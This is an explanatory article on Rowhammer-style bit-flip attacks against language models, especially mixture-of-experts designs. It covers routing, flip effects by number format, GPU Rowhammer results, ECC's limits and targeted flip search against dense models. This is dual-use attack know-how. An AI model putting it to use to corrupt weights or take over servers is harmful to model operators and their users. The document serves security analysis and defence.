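# Rowhammer-style bit flips in mixture-of-experts language models

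## How a mixture-of-experts model works, and what one flipped bit does to a weight

A mixture-of-experts language model uses only a small part of its weights for each token, so a fault in an unused weight may have no effect. But a few weights determine which of the others the model uses. The question is whether this design makes the model harder or easier to damage with bit flips than a dense model, which uses all its weights for every token.

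A language model writes by predicting one token (a word or piece of a word) after another. Its weights are the billions of numbers it learns in training, which stay in memory chips while it runs. A bit flip changes a stored 0 to a 1, or the reverse. Some flips are accidents, caused by cosmic radiation for example, but an attacker can also cause them with Rowhammer, which flips bits in a memory row by rapidly and repeatedly activating neighbouring rows.

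### The layer and its router

Nearly all large language models are transformers: stacks of layers with the same design, 32 of them in one well-known model and 48 in another. Each token passes through the stack as a vector, a list of numbers that every layer updates. A layer has two main parts. The attention block brings information from earlier tokens into the current token's vector. The feed-forward network then works on each token's vector separately. *Reliability Under Randomness* (2026) gives the textbook form of the dense version:

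$$\mathrm{FFN}(x) = W_2 \cdot \mathrm{ReLU}(W_1 \cdot x)$$

A standard feed-forward layer multiplies the vector by one matrix of weights, sets the negative results to zero, and multiplies again by a second matrix. Many current models use a variant with three matrices, which also uses every weight for every token.

A mixture-of-experts layer keeps the attention block and replaces the single feed-forward network with several, which stand side by side. These are the experts. A small matrix W, the router, has one column of weights per expert and scores the experts for each token. Lin, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Groundhog Bit-Flip Attack*, write the computation like this, for a token with vector h:

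$$z = hW, \qquad g = \mathrm{softmax}(\mathrm{TopK}(z, k)), \qquad y = \sum_{i} g_i\, E_i(h)$$

The first step gives z, which holds one score per expert. An expert's score is the sum of the token's numbers, each multiplied by the matching weight in that expert's column. Top-k selection keeps the k highest scores and drops the rest. The softmax turns the remaining scores into positive shares that add up to 1 by dividing $e^{z_i}$ for each selected expert by the sum of those exponentials. The layer's output y is the sum of the selected experts' outputs, each multiplied by its share. An expert outside the top k has a share of zero, so, as *Mixtral of Experts* (2024) points out, the software can save computation by skipping that expert.

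Take a toy layer with four experts and k = 2, and a token whose vector has only two numbers, h = (1, 2).

| Expert | Router column | Score | Selected? | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 1) | 0 + 2 = 2.0 | yes | 0.73 |
| 2 | (0.5, −0.5) | 0.5 − 1 = −0.5 | no | 0 |
| 3 | (−1, 1) | −1 + 2 = 1.0 | yes | 0.27 |
| 4 | (0.2, 0.3) | 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8 | no | 0 |

Since e² ≈ 7.39 and e¹ ≈ 2.72, which add up to 10.11, expert 1's share is 7.39 / 10.11 ≈ 0.73 and expert 3's is 2.72 / 10.11 ≈ 0.27. Suppose expert 1 turns the token's vector into (1, 0) and expert 3 turns it into (3, −1). The layer's output is then 0.73 × (1, 0) + 0.27 × (3, −1), or about (1.54, −0.27).

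Experts 2 and 4 did not run, so a flipped bit in their weights would not have changed the output for this token. The router used all eight of its weights, however, and expert 4 scored only 0.2 below expert 3, so a slightly larger weight in expert 4's column would have caused the router to select it instead of expert 3.

Some designs add shared experts, which process every token alongside the routed experts selected for it. Lin and colleagues give DeepSeek-V3 as an example and say that shared experts hold common knowledge while routed experts specialise. A fault in a shared expert is like a fault in a dense model, because every token passes through that expert.

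Designers have also been making experts smaller. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) defines *granularity* as the ratio of an expert's inner width to that of the dense network it replaces. With smaller experts, a layer can hold more of them and use a smaller fraction at once.

### How much of the model is idle

Developers therefore publish both the total number of parameters (here, weights) in these models and the number active for any one token. Mixtral-8x7B has 46.7 billion in total and uses 12.9 billion per token, according to Mistral AI's launch announcement, *Mixtral of experts*. Alibaba's Qwen team lists 30.5 billion and 3.3 billion for Qwen3-30B-A3B. For Mistral Large 4, a model from late 2026, Mistral AI's documentation gives 1.05 trillion and 49 billion, with a separate vision encoder of 1.6 billion. Its active count is slightly uncertain, because *Mistral Large 4*, a news.at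 article on the release of the weights, takes a figure of about 52 billion from the model card.

The table adds three models from the list that Lin and colleagues compiled for their experiments. The percentages are simple division.

| Model | Total | Active per token | Active share | Routed experts per layer | Used per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral-8x7B | 46.7B | 12.9B | 28% | 8 | 2 |
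| Phi-3.5-MoE | 41.9B | 6.6B | 16% | 16 | 2 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 15.7B | 2.4B | 15% | 64 | 6 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 30.5B | 3.3B | 11% | 128 | 8 |
| Mistral Large 4 | 1.05T | 49B | 5% | 128 | 4 (plus 1 shared) |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 80.0B | 3.0B | 4% | 512 | 10 |

For each token, Mixtral uses a quarter of its experts but 28% of its weights, because every token also uses the attention layers, the routers, and the tables that turn tokens into vectors and back. If A is the number of weights that every token uses and E is the number in the experts, then A + E = 46.7 billion (the total) and A + E/4 = 12.9 billion (the weights used per token), so the experts hold about 45 billion weights and everything else about 1.6 billion. The same calculation for Qwen3-30B-A3B gives 29 billion and 1.5 billion. In both models, at least 95% of the weights belong to routed experts.

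"Idle" here means idle for one token. An answer runs to hundreds of tokens, and the router may well skip an expert for one token and select it for the next. An expert's activation frequency is the share of tokens for which the router selects it. If a router spread its tokens evenly, each Mixtral expert would have a frequency of 25% and each Qwen3-30B-A3B expert 6.25%, but real routers select some experts more often than others.

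The router holds a tiny share of the model's weights. *How Sparse Probability Maps Shape Mixture-of-Experts Routing* (2026) reports router weight counts for two small research models. The routers hold 83,000 of the larger model's 1.01 billion weights, or about one in 12,000, and 33,000 of the smaller model's 297 million. A router needs one weight for each pairing of an expert with a number in the token's vector. The larger model has four mixture-of-experts layers with 27 experts each and vectors 768 numbers long, so its routers have 4 × 27 × 768 = 82,944 weights.

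### The same flip in different number formats

How much one flipped bit changes a weight depends on what that bit stands for, and so on the format in which the memory holds the number. Floating-point formats work like scientific notation in base 2. One bit gives the sign, a group of exponent bits sets the scale, and the remaining bits (the mantissa) fill in the digits. For ordinary values the number is

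$$\pm\, 1.\text{mantissa} \times 2^{\,\text{exponent field} - \text{bias}}$$

where the bias is a fixed offset that lets the field represent small scales as well as large ones. FP16, a 16-bit format, has five exponent bits and a bias of 15. BF16 also takes 16 bits but gives eight of them to the exponent, with a bias of 127, and so trades precision for range.

A weight of 0.5 is 1.0 × 2⁻¹. In FP16, its exponent field holds 14, or 01110 in binary. Flipping the top bit of that field changes it to 11110, or 30, and the weight becomes 2¹⁵, or 32,768. In BF16, the exponent field holds 126, or 01111110. The same flip changes it to 11111110, or 254, and the weight becomes 2¹²⁷, or about 1.7 × 10³⁸. Sun, Coalson and colleagues (2025) use this BF16 case in *Demystifying the Resilience of Large Language Model Inference* to explain why a single weight can wreck a model's output.

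INT8 has no exponent. It stores whole numbers from −128 to 127, and a scale factor shared by a group of weights converts these numbers to real values. For example, 5 is stored as 00000101, and flipping its top bit gives 10000101, which is −123. If the scale factor maps 127 to a weight of 0.5, the flip changes the weight from about 0.02 to about −0.48. That is a large error for one weight, but the new value is no larger in magnitude than those other weights in the group might have.

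| Format | Stored value | Bits before and after | Value after the flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 0.5 | exponent 01111110 → 11111110 | about 1.7 × 10³⁸ |
| FP16 | 0.5 | exponent 01110 → 11110 | 32,768 |
| FP8 | 0.5 | exponent 0110 → 1110 | 128 |
| INT8 | 5 | whole number 00000101 → 10000101 | −123 |

The FP8 row assumes the common layout with four exponent bits and leaves out any scale factor. The table includes it because large mixture-of-experts models now ship in such formats. Mistral Large 3, which has 675 billion parameters, comes in FP8, and Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 3 675B Instruct 2512* model card also offers a 4-bit version, NVFP4, for older hardware. Mistral AI's *Mistral Small 4* page does the same for a smaller model, and Qwen publishes an FP8 edition of Qwen3-30B-A3B. So the BF16 number is a worst case that many deployed models no longer face, at least in most of their weights.

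Even in BF16, most flips do little harm. Flipping the sign bit of 0.5 gives −0.5, and flipping the lowest mantissa bit changes the value by 0.004. The exponent bit just below the top one is already 1 for 0.5, so flipping it shrinks the weight to about 3 × 10⁻²⁰, which effectively deletes it. The top exponent bit is the dangerous one because it is 0 for every weight with magnitude below 2, which includes most weights, so a flip can only change it to 1.

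In the 32-bit format FP32, flipping the top exponent bit of a weight between 1 and 2 in size sets all eight exponent bits to 1, a pattern the format reserves for infinity and NaN ("not a number"). Flipping that bit in 1.5 gives NaN, and any sum that includes a NaN is also NaN. Lin and colleagues mistakenly give the result as about 3.1 × 10³⁸, but their broader point, that a flip's effect varies enormously with the kind of bit, still holds.

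Measurements by Sun and colleagues are consistent with the arithmetic. They injected faults into several language models and sorted the damaged answers by the highest flipped bit. The top exponent bit accounted for the largest share of wrong answers, and flips confined to the mantissa never produced garbled text. In tests on Qwen2.5-7B, a dense model, versions compressed to 8 and 4 bits kept nearly 100% of their fault-free performance, while the BF16 version lost noticeably more. These flips were in random weights. Compressed models also have scale factors, which are usually floating-point numbers, and a bad flip in one would rescale every weight in its group.

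### Faults that stay, faults that pass, and faults that someone chose

Rowhammer causes memory faults, which are flips in stored weights. A memory fault affects every computation that uses the weight until the correct value is restored, for instance by reloading the model. A computation fault is a flip in an intermediate result in the processor's arithmetic, and it affects only one calculation.

A corrupted weight and a computation fault spread differently. A layer computes each number of its output by multiplying input numbers by weights and adding the products, so a corrupted weight affects the same position in the output for every token. Sun and colleagues traced one such fault in a dense model and found an entire column of the output wrong, one entry per token. After the next layer, the whole output was wrong. A computation fault starts as one wrong number for one token. In their example,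 it spread along that token's row, and then a normalisation step, which rescales a token's vector to a standard size, largely suppressed it.

They injected more than 13 million faults, each at a uniformly random place in the models' main weight matrices or in the outputs of those matrices. They tested one-bit and two-bit computation faults but only two-bit memory faults, because they assumed the hardware had ECC, extra stored bits that let memory correct one flipped bit in a word and detect two. Across all models and tasks, performance fell by 2.28% on average. The largest drop was 13.09%, for Qwen2.5-7B solving grade-school maths problems under memory faults. On those problems, repeated or meaningless tokens appeared in 13.28% of outputs under memory faults, against roughly 1% under computation faults.

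Two random flips in a 16-bit weight have a 12.5% chance of including the top exponent bit. This is close to the 13.28%, which may mean that nearly every flip of that bit ruined the answer and most other flips did little. Sun and colleagues do not make this comparison, and part of the match may be luck.

The experiment restored the weight after every run. A real server would keep using the corrupted weight, so a bad flip that goes unnoticed damages later users' answers too. The average loss per run is therefore a poor measure of the harm a single persistent memory fault does to an operator.

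Sun and colleagues' averages are a worse guide to deliberate attacks, because they measured random faults and included many harmless flips. An attacker picks a bit for the damage that flipping it does, so the relevant number is close to the worst case. Picking well takes knowledge of the weights. Lin and colleagues assume that the attacker has a copy, which is realistic for any model whose developer publishes them. *Mistral Large 4 (Le Chonk) is now open weight* announced such a release, of Mistral AI's trillion-parameter model, in October 2026.

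The difference between random and targeted bit flips is especially large in a mixture-of-experts model. In the research model with 83,000 router weights, a random flip would land in a router about once in 12,000 tries. Those odds don't matter to an attacker who can flip the bit he wants, but his ability to do that depends on the memory chip.

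## Rowhammer: how it flips bits and what has been shown on GPUs

GPUs, the processors that run most large language models, keep the weights in dynamic random-access memory (DRAM). A DRAM chip stores each bit in a cell, a tiny capacitor that is either charged or empty. Capacitors leak, so the chip has to refresh every cell at regular intervals by reading its value and writing it back at full strength.

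The cells form rows of one or two kilobytes, enough for 512 to 1,024 weights in a 16-bit format, and thousands of rows make up a bank. To read a single weight, the chip must activate the whole row by copying it into a buffer shared by the whole bank. The buffer holds one row at a time, so the chip must activate a row again when a program returns to it after reading another row in the bank.

Activating a row changes the voltage on a wire that runs along it, and each change makes the cells in nearby rows leak charge slightly faster. Thousands of activations between two refreshes can drain a nearby cell so far that the chip reads the opposite value. The next refresh then writes the wrong value back at full strength, so the error persists. The attacker only reads his own data, so he doesn't need permission to access the victim's.

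### The threshold, and why refresh is not enough

A chip's activation threshold is the smallest number of activations that flips a bit in a nearby row. In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) collected published thresholds and added one of their own for the RTX A6000, an NVIDIA workstation GPU.

| Memory type | Typical use | Activations needed |
|---|---|---|
| DDR3 | older computers | 139,000 |
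| DDR4 | computers | 10,000 |
| LPDDR4 | phones | 4,800 |
| HBM2 | data-centre GPUs | about 20,000 |
| GDDR6 (RTX A6000) | workstation GPUs | about 12,300 |

The threshold fell about 29-fold from DDR3 to LPDDR4 because manufacturers made cells smaller and packed them closer together. The A6000 figure is the lowest threshold among the eight flips researchers found when they tested about 1% of one card's memory. Weaker cells may exist elsewhere, so the figure is an upper limit on the minimum threshold.

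Ordinary refresh can't stop the attack because it is too slow. The A6000 refreshes all its rows once every 23 milliseconds. A bank needs about 45 nanoseconds between two activations, so it has time for roughly 500,000 of them in one refresh cycle. An attacker needs 12,300, which take about 0.55 milliseconds. To refresh every row within that time, the chip would have to refresh about 40 times as often. It already issues a refresh command every 1.4 microseconds, so it would have to issue one every 35 nanoseconds, which is less time than a single activation takes.

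DRAM makers therefore added trackers, which look for rows with unusually many activations and refresh their neighbours early. Counting activations for every row would take up a lot of space on the chip, so the usual trackers follow only a few rows per bank, and some check only at certain moments. If an attacker activates more rows than the tracker can follow, the tracker misses some of the rows that do the damage. Researchers have bypassed trackers in DDR4 and DDR5 memory this way. Lin and colleagues concluded from the A6000's behaviour under attack that it has a similar tracker with the same weakness.

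### Eight flips on an A6000

GPUHammer was the first Rowhammer attack on a discrete GPU, meaning one with its own memory. Lin and colleagues tested four banks on each of three NVIDIA GPUs and spent 30 hours on each bank. The A6000 produced eight flips, with at least one in each bank and no two in the same row. The other two GPUs, an A100 with HBM2e memory and a laptop RTX 3080 with GDDR6, produced none.

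Bit flips on the A6000 can severely reduce a neural network's accuracy. The researchers tested four of the eight flips on each of five image classifiers with FP16 weights. They made 50 attempts per flip, with a different weight in the vulnerable cell each time, and reported the worst result. The table gives top-1 accuracy, the share of images for which the model's first answer was right, for one flip in the top exponent bit and one in the mantissa.

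| Model | Undamaged | Flip in top exponent bit | Flip in mantissa |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.66% | 0.10% | 56.64% |
| VGG16 | 72.22% | 0.08% | 72.20% |
| ResNet50 | 80.26% | 0.08% | 80.24% |
| DenseNet161 | 77.20% | 0.08% | 77.20% |
| InceptionV3 | 69.92% | 0.04% | 69.84% |

The test images fall into 1,000 categories, so random guessing is right 0.1% of the time. One flipped bit reduced all five models to that accuracy. The mantissa flip had almost no effect even in the worst case, as expected from FP16 arithmetic.

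A worst-of-50 figure overstates the average effect of one flip. With the exponent flip in the table, the average loss across the five models was 20% of their original accuracy after two attempts and more than 99% after eight. So some of the inflated weights did little damage, and the attacker needed several tries to find one that mattered. Repeated tries were practical because all 50 attempts took about half an hour.

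GPUHammer required the attacker and the victim to take turns on the same GPU, as some cloud services allow. The victim's weights had to lie in the same memory bank as data the attacker controlled, and ECC had to be off. All five models attacked were dense and small by current standards. The experiment showed that Rowhammer bit flips in GPU memory can make a model give wrong answers, but it did not test a language model or a mixture of experts.

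### The chip decides which bits can flip

Of the eight flips, three were in bit 0 (the lowest bit of a byte), three in bit 6, and one each in bits 4 and 7 (the highest). Six changed a 0 to a 1, and two changed a 1 to a 0.

Hammering drains charge from memory cells. In some regions of a chip a charged cell stores a 1, so draining it flips the bit to 0, while in other regions the encoding is reversed and the bit flips from 0 to 1. A given cell can normally flip in only one direction. Its chance of flipping depends on the data around it. Lin and colleagues found that the other bits in the same row had more influence than the data in the hammered rows.

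This matters for weights because the top exponent bit of an ordinary weight is 0, and only a flip from 0 to 1 can make the weight very large. In FP16, that bit is bit 6 of the weight's second byte. Two of the eight flips changed it from 0 to 1, and those two ruined the classifiers. A third flip, the harmless one in the table, also changed bit 6 from 0 to 1, but in the first byte of a weight, where it is part of the mantissa.

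The same three cells would do different things to weights in other formats, and the layouts are enough to work out what:

- In BF16, the top exponent bit has the same position as in FP16, so the two ruinous flips would still be ruinous.
- In FP8, a weight is a single byte and bit 6 is always the top exponent bit. All three flips would hit it, although each would do less damage than in FP16.
- In INT8, bit 6 is worth 64. The stored number 5 would become 69, a moderate error.
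- In FP32, a weight is four bytes long and the dangerous bit is in the last of them. None of the eight cells lined up with it, and the researchers could do only limited damage to FP32 models.

Many studies of bit flips in neural networks simulate the flips in software and assume that the attacker can change any bit. In the 2025 attack on an A6000 GPU, the attacker could change only eight bits, across four memory banks. The attacker had to find a vulnerable cell first, then place a useful weight in memory so that the bit to be flipped was stored in that cell.

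### From eight flips to hundreds of thousands

In 2026, several groups published stronger attacks on NVIDIA GPUs that cause far more bit flips than before. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) compares its own attack with four earlier ones. All the counts in the table are for GPUs with ECC off.

| Attack | GPU | Flips per gigabyte |
|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | A6000 | 16 |
| GeForge | A6000 | 18 |
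| GPUBreach | A6000 | 45 |
| GDDRHammer | A6000 | 758 |
| GPUThor | A4000 | 72,768 |
| GPUThor | A4500 | 75,024 |
| GPUThor | A6000 | 114,488 |
| GPUThor | A5000 | 377,552 |

GPUThor's gain comes mostly from directing a larger share of its row activations at the rows that cause bit flips, rather than at those that distract the tracker. Its flip rates are close to those of the best attacks on ordinary computer memory, which reach about 550,000 flips per gigabyte on DDR4. The researchers tested four banks per card, so GPUThor's per-gigabyte figures are extrapolated from a small part of each card's memory.

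The reported gain over GPUHammer is up to 23,500 times, but that number compares the new method on an A5000 with the old method on an A6000. With both methods on the same card, the gain was 143 times on the A5000 and 2,602 times on the A6000. The old method produced 658 flips on the A5000, against about 20 on each of the other three cards. This 30-fold difference between similar GPUs under the same attack is a good reason not to conclude much from any single card, including those on which researchers found no flips.

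A gigabyte has about 8.6 billion bits, so even the A5000's 377,552 flips per gigabyte amount to only about one bit in 23,000. On the A6000, about one in 75,000 flipped. An attacker who needs to flip a particular bit of a particular weight still has to match that bit to a suitable cell. The attack is easier if greatly enlarging any weight is enough. If flips were spread evenly over bit positions and directions, one in 32 would change the top exponent bit of an FP16 weight from 0 to 1, affecting nearly 12,000 weights per gigabyte on the A5000. This is a rough estimate, because GPUHammer's eight flips were not evenly spread.

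### Attacks that skip the weights

Newer attacks also shifted the target from the weights to the GPU's page tables, which are stored in the same DRAM. Page tables translate the addresses a program uses into physical locations in memory, and they stop one program from reaching another's data. *GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) used bit flips to corrupt an entry in the attacker's own page table, which gave the attacker read and write access to all the memory on the GPU.

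With that access, they copied a language model's weights out of GPU memory. They also changed a single instruction in a mathematics library that many models use, which cut accuracy from as much as 80% to 0% without changing any weights. They then took over the host computer. GPUHammer needed a victim on the same GPU, but this attack also works on a machine with one user if that user runs a malicious program, even without administrator rights.

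GeForge and GDDRHammer also attack page tables. Schneier (2026), in *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips*, relays that GeForge caused 1,171 bit flips on an RTX 3060, a consumer card, and 202 on an RTX 6000. The attack on the RTX 3060 gave the attacker full control of the host.

This threatens a model's weights more than a higher flip rate would. The chip still determines which bits can flip, but an attacker now needs only one suitable flip in a page table to write any data anywhere in memory. The attacker could then overwrite a router as easily as an expert. On the A6000, GPUThor also cut the time to find a usable flip and take control from 21.9 hours with the GPUHammer method to 1.1 minutes.

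### What ECC does and where it fails

ECC stores a few check bits alongside each block of data. It assigns each bit in the block a number and sets the check bits so that, when one bit flips, the pattern of failed checks gives that bit's number in binary. The memory controller then flips that bit back.

If several bits flip, the checks give the XOR of their numbers, which means adding the binary digits column by column and dropping the carries. Suppose bits 1, 2 and 6 of a small block flip:

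$$001 \oplus 010 \oplus 110 = 101$$

The result is 5, so the controller flips bit 5, which was correct, leaving four bits wrong. To detect double flips, an extra check bit records whether the number of 1s is odd or even. Two flips don't change this, but other checks fail, so the controller detects an error it can't repair. Three flips change it just as one flip does, so the controller treats them as a single flip.

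NVIDIA doesn't publish its error-correcting code, but the GPUThor tests suggest that the code protects blocks of 16 bytes, or eight FP16 weights. With ECC off, the researchers found almost 189,000 flips across their four GPUs. Two flips fell in the same block 387 times, and three did so twice. More than 99% of the flips were therefore alone in their block, and ECC would have corrected them.

They then turned ECC on and attacked four banks of the A6000. This caused 94 errors that the GPU detected but couldn't correct, about one an hour, and one silent error, in which three flips led the controller to change a fourth bit. Each detected error stops every program on the GPU and forces a reset. If a reset takes 0.3 hours, a continuous attack can make the GPU unavailable for nearly a quarter of the time.

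ECC with GPUThor therefore still protects well against silent corruption of weights. An attacker can crash the server, but the operator will notice and load clean weights after the reset. To corrupt a weight unnoticed, the attacker needs three flips in the same 16 bytes, on bits that matter.

ECC protects page tables less well. Lin and colleagues used the silent error to take control of the host with ECC on, even when the host's IOMMU, the hardware that limits which parts of main memory a device can reach, was also on. They could also use some of the detected errors, because the corrupted data stays readable for about 10 milliseconds before the GPU stops its programs, but that attack worked only with the IOMMU off.

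The GPUThor researchers tested ECC only on the A6000, because they rented the other three cards from a cloud provider that didn't let them turn it on. They estimate that the A5000 would suffer a detected error every 20 minutes, but nobody has published a test. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* incorrectly applies the ECC result to all four cards.

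ECC slows the GPU and takes up memory, which explains why many operators leave it off. On the A6000, Lin and colleagues found that it slowed machine-learning programs by 3% to 10%, cut memory bandwidth by up to 12%, and reduced usable memory by about 6.5%, or roughly 3 of the card's 48 gigabytes. When serving a language model, a 10% slowdown means roughly 10% fewer tokens from the same hardware. GPUBreach reports that two cloud providers rent out A6000 and A4000 GPUs with ECC off by default.

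NVIDIA's advice has changed with the attacks. After GPUHammer, it told customers to switch on system-level ECC, which the GPU's memory controller runs, according to TechRepublic's *NVIDIA Issues Advisory After Demo of First Rowhammer Attack on GPUs*. It issued a new notice on 21 August 2026, according to The Next Web. OSG (2026), a network of research computing centres, passed on to its members the guidance that operators should combine ECC with an active IOMMU, watch for memory errors and unexpected resets, and review who shares a GPU with whom. OSG added that neither ECC alone nor a driver update fully fixes the problem.

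Monitoring corrected errors helps detect Rowhammer, because every corrected flip raises a counter and a sudden increase is a sign of an attack. However, according to the GPUThor study, the counter becomes unreliable after a few thousand corrected errors, and a silent error looks like a successful correction.

### Other protections, and GPUs that have not flipped

Several protections work without ECC in the memory controller. NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU divides a data-centre GPU among users and gives each separate memory channels. Users therefore don't share memory banks, so an attacker has no rows next to a victim's. NVIDIA's confidential-computing mode has the same effect because it gives one customer the whole GPU. Both would have stopped the GPUHammer attack on another user's weights. Neither changes the memory cells themselves, and Lin and colleagues didn't test attacks inside such a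 partition.

Software can also make the attack less convenient. GPUHammer relied on a predictable mapping between a program's memory addresses and physical rows. If the GPU driver shuffled that mapping on every run, an attacker would have to work it out again each time, though the shuffling might reduce speed.

Two newer designs improve on the tracker. Refresh management gives the memory chip extra time for protective refreshes when a bank is very busy. Per-row activation counting keeps a count for every row, so an attacker can't defeat it by hammering more rows than it can track. When Lin and colleagues published GPUHammer in August 2025, they knew of no commercial system with either design. A year later they named refresh management, which some GPUs with GDDR6X memory use, as a possible reason GPUThor failed on the GDDR6X cards they tried. Nobody has yet measured the overhead of these defences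 on GPUs.

Recent data-centre GPUs also have on-die ECC, which corrects errors inside the memory chip. NVIDIA's Hopper and Blackwell GPUs that support it switch it on automatically, according to TechSpot's *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack*. On-die ECC makes Rowhammer harder to carry out and harder to study. If hammering flips one bit in a block and the chip repairs it, a researcher can't tell that cell from one that never flipped. Several flips in one block can still defeat on-die ECC, as they can defeat ECC in the controller.

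GPUThor produced no flips on GPUs with HBM, on GDDR6X cards or on newer GDDR6 cards, and The Next Web reports the same for GDDR7. The HBM result matters most here because operators normally run the largest models on data-centre GPUs that use HBM. Mistral Large 4 would fill 22 A6000 cards even at one byte per weight. A smaller mixture-of-experts model, Qwen3-30B-A3B in FP8, takes about 31 gigabytes and fits on a single A6000, the card that researchers have attacked most.

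The lack of flips on HBM is encouraging but weak evidence of safety. Laboratory tests with direct access to the chips flipped bits in HBM2 at a threshold of around 20,000 activations, so the cells themselves are vulnerable. A different tracker or on-die ECC may have protected the GPUs so far, or the attacks may have failed because they were designed for another kind of memory. Lin and colleagues read an earlier NVIDIA notice as suggesting that Hopper and Blackwell GPUs may be affected. The A6000 had a tracker too, and in about a year the published flip count on it rose from 16 per gigabyte to 114,488.

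## Targeted bit flips in dense models

An attacker looks for the most harmful bit flip, which in a dense model does severe damage. Until 2019, though, most evidence suggested that neural networks tolerate damage to their weights well. Developers can delete many of a network's weights to make it faster and lose little accuracy. In one experiment, random errors in 2,600 of an image classifier's 2.5 million weights reduced its accuracy by no more than 5%.

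### One exponent bit in an image classifier

Hong, Frigo and colleagues (2019), in *Terminal Brain Damage*, measured how much damage a single bit flip can do in 19 image classifiers with FP32 weights. In eight small models, they tested every bit of every weight, one at a time. In the larger ones, they tested a sample. Most of the 19 had at least one weight where one flip reduced accuracy by more than 90%. In a typical model, 40% to 50% of the weights had a bit whose flip reduced accuracy by more than 10%.

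Flips in exponent bits caused almost all the damage, because those bits set a number's scale. The share of vulnerable weights is close to half because most of these networks use ReLU, which sets negative results to zero. An inflated positive weight tends to produce huge positive results, which pass through, while an inflated negative weight tends to produce huge negative results, which ReLU erases. Giving one small model an activation function that lets negative results through raised its share of vulnerable weights from 50% to 99%.

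An attacker who can't control where a flip lands still has a decent chance of damaging such a model. If half the weights have one dangerous bit out of 32, about one random flip in 64 does serious harm. Hong and colleagues made these measurements by flipping bits in software. They also simulated a cloud service in which attacker and victim share a computer, and concluded that Rowhammer could cut accuracy by up to 99% even if the attacker knew nothing about the model.

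### Ranking flips by their effect on the loss

Testing every flip takes too long for larger models. Hong and colleagues estimated that it would take 942 days for a classifier with 138 million weights. In *Bit-Flip Attack*, also from 2019, Rakin, He and Fan introduced progressive bit search, which estimates the effect of most flips instead of testing them.

The estimate uses the loss, a number that is high when the model's predictions are bad. Training works by lowering it. For each weight w, the gradient ∂L/∂w gives the rate at which the loss L changes as the weight changes. If a flip changes the weight by Δw, the loss changes by roughly

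$$\Delta L \approx \frac{\partial L}{\partial w}\,\Delta w$$

Suppose one flip would change a weight by 0.5, and that weight's gradient is 0.2. The estimated rise in the loss is the product, 0.1. Another flip would change a weight with a gradient of 3 by only 0.01, so its estimated rise is 0.03 and the first flip ranks higher.

A single backward pass gives the gradients of all the model's weights, so ranking the candidate flips takes little computation. The ranking is rough because the formula holds only for small changes, and flips can cause large ones. The search therefore tries the top candidates on the model and keeps the flip that raises the loss most. It then recomputes the gradients on the damaged model and repeats the process. The attacker needs a copy of the weights and a small set of inputs, but not the training data. *SBFA* (Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan, 2025) reports that searches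 of this kind needed as few as three flips to drastically reduce a network's accuracy.

### Why billions of weights don't protect a model

One bad weight can matter even in a language model with eight billion weights, about 300 times as many as a common image classifier has. The extra weights do help against small errors, because each number in a layer's output is a sum of thousands of products and barely changes if a few of them are slightly wrong.

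A single extreme weight can dominate a sum. If 4,096 products have weights around 0.02 and inputs around 1, their sum is only about 82 even when they all have the same sign. If a bit flip in FP16 turns one of those weights into 32,768, that weight's product is about 400 times as large as all the others together.

The error then reaches every later layer, because each layer adds its output to the token's vector instead of replacing it. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. If the stream contains a huge number, each later multiplication by a matrix spreads a share of the error to every number in the result.

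Normalisation doesn't repair this, because it divides the whole vector by its root mean square. If 4,095 numbers are around 1 and one is 32,768, the root mean square is about 512, so the bad number becomes 64 and the others shrink to around 0.002. The calculation stays finite, but almost everything the model had computed about that token is lost. A corrupted weight does this to nearly every token. In BF16, the bad number can be so large that the calculation overflows and produces NaN instead.

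Some damaging flips don't create extreme weights. The error in a layer's output is the change in the weight multiplied by the input, so a moderate change does great harm if the input is very large. In language models, a few positions in the token vector often have far larger values than the rest. Wang, Larson and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs*, suspect that these outliers partly explain why some models are more fragile than others, but haven't tested this.

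### One flip in a language model

Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan looked for single bit flips that ruin a language model while keeping the changed weight within the normal range of its layer. Such a weight is harder to detect and less likely to crash the software. They attacked seven dense models with 1.7 to 14 billion weights. They had full copies of the weights and made the flips in software.

In BF16, one bit flip reduced each of the seven models' scores to zero on MMLU, a multiple-choice test on which they had scored 53% to 77%. One flip also reduced their scores to zero on a test of classifying text as positive or negative. Random guessing would score 25% and 50% respectively, so the damaged models were no longer giving usable answers.

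Each result is the best of three runs on only 100 questions, so small differences are unreliable, but luck can't explain a fall from 70% to zero. In each BF16 test, between 7 and 62 of the 100 candidate bits could each push the model below chance when flipped alone, so the attack didn't depend on one rare bit. In Llama-3.1-8B, many of these bits were in one matrix near the input, and when the researchers excluded that matrix, they found 18 more elsewhere. A flip chosen on MMLU also damaged performance on other tasks, cutting Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 62% to zero on grade-school maths and from 83% to 41% on easy science questions.

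The damage depends heavily on which bits are flipped. In an earlier study that Guo and colleagues cite, a 1.8-billion-weight Qwen model still scored 94% on the sentiment test after 500 flips, all of them to sign bits. One flip chosen by SBFA reduced the same model's score to zero.

Wang and colleagues found much less damage when they tested many chosen flips instead of reporting only the most damaging one. They applied five published selection methods to Llama-2-7B, Gemma-2-2B and Mistral-7B, took the top 64 bits from each method, and flipped them one at a time in INT8 weights, again in software. Of the 960 flips, 747 cut MMLU accuracy by less than a tenth, and 125 cut it by half or more. Almost all of these 125 were in Mistral-7B. Progressive bit search found 44 of them in Mistral, three in Gemma and none in Llama.

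The count for Llama is misleading, though, because its undamaged accuracy was only 47.1%. A flip that reduces the model to guessing, at 25%, removes only 47% of that accuracy, just short of half. One of the five methods produced 63 flips in Llama that cut accuracy by between a tenth and a half. Of that method's 64 flips, 61 raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts real text, from about 8 to more than 1,000, so those flips had probably broken the model.

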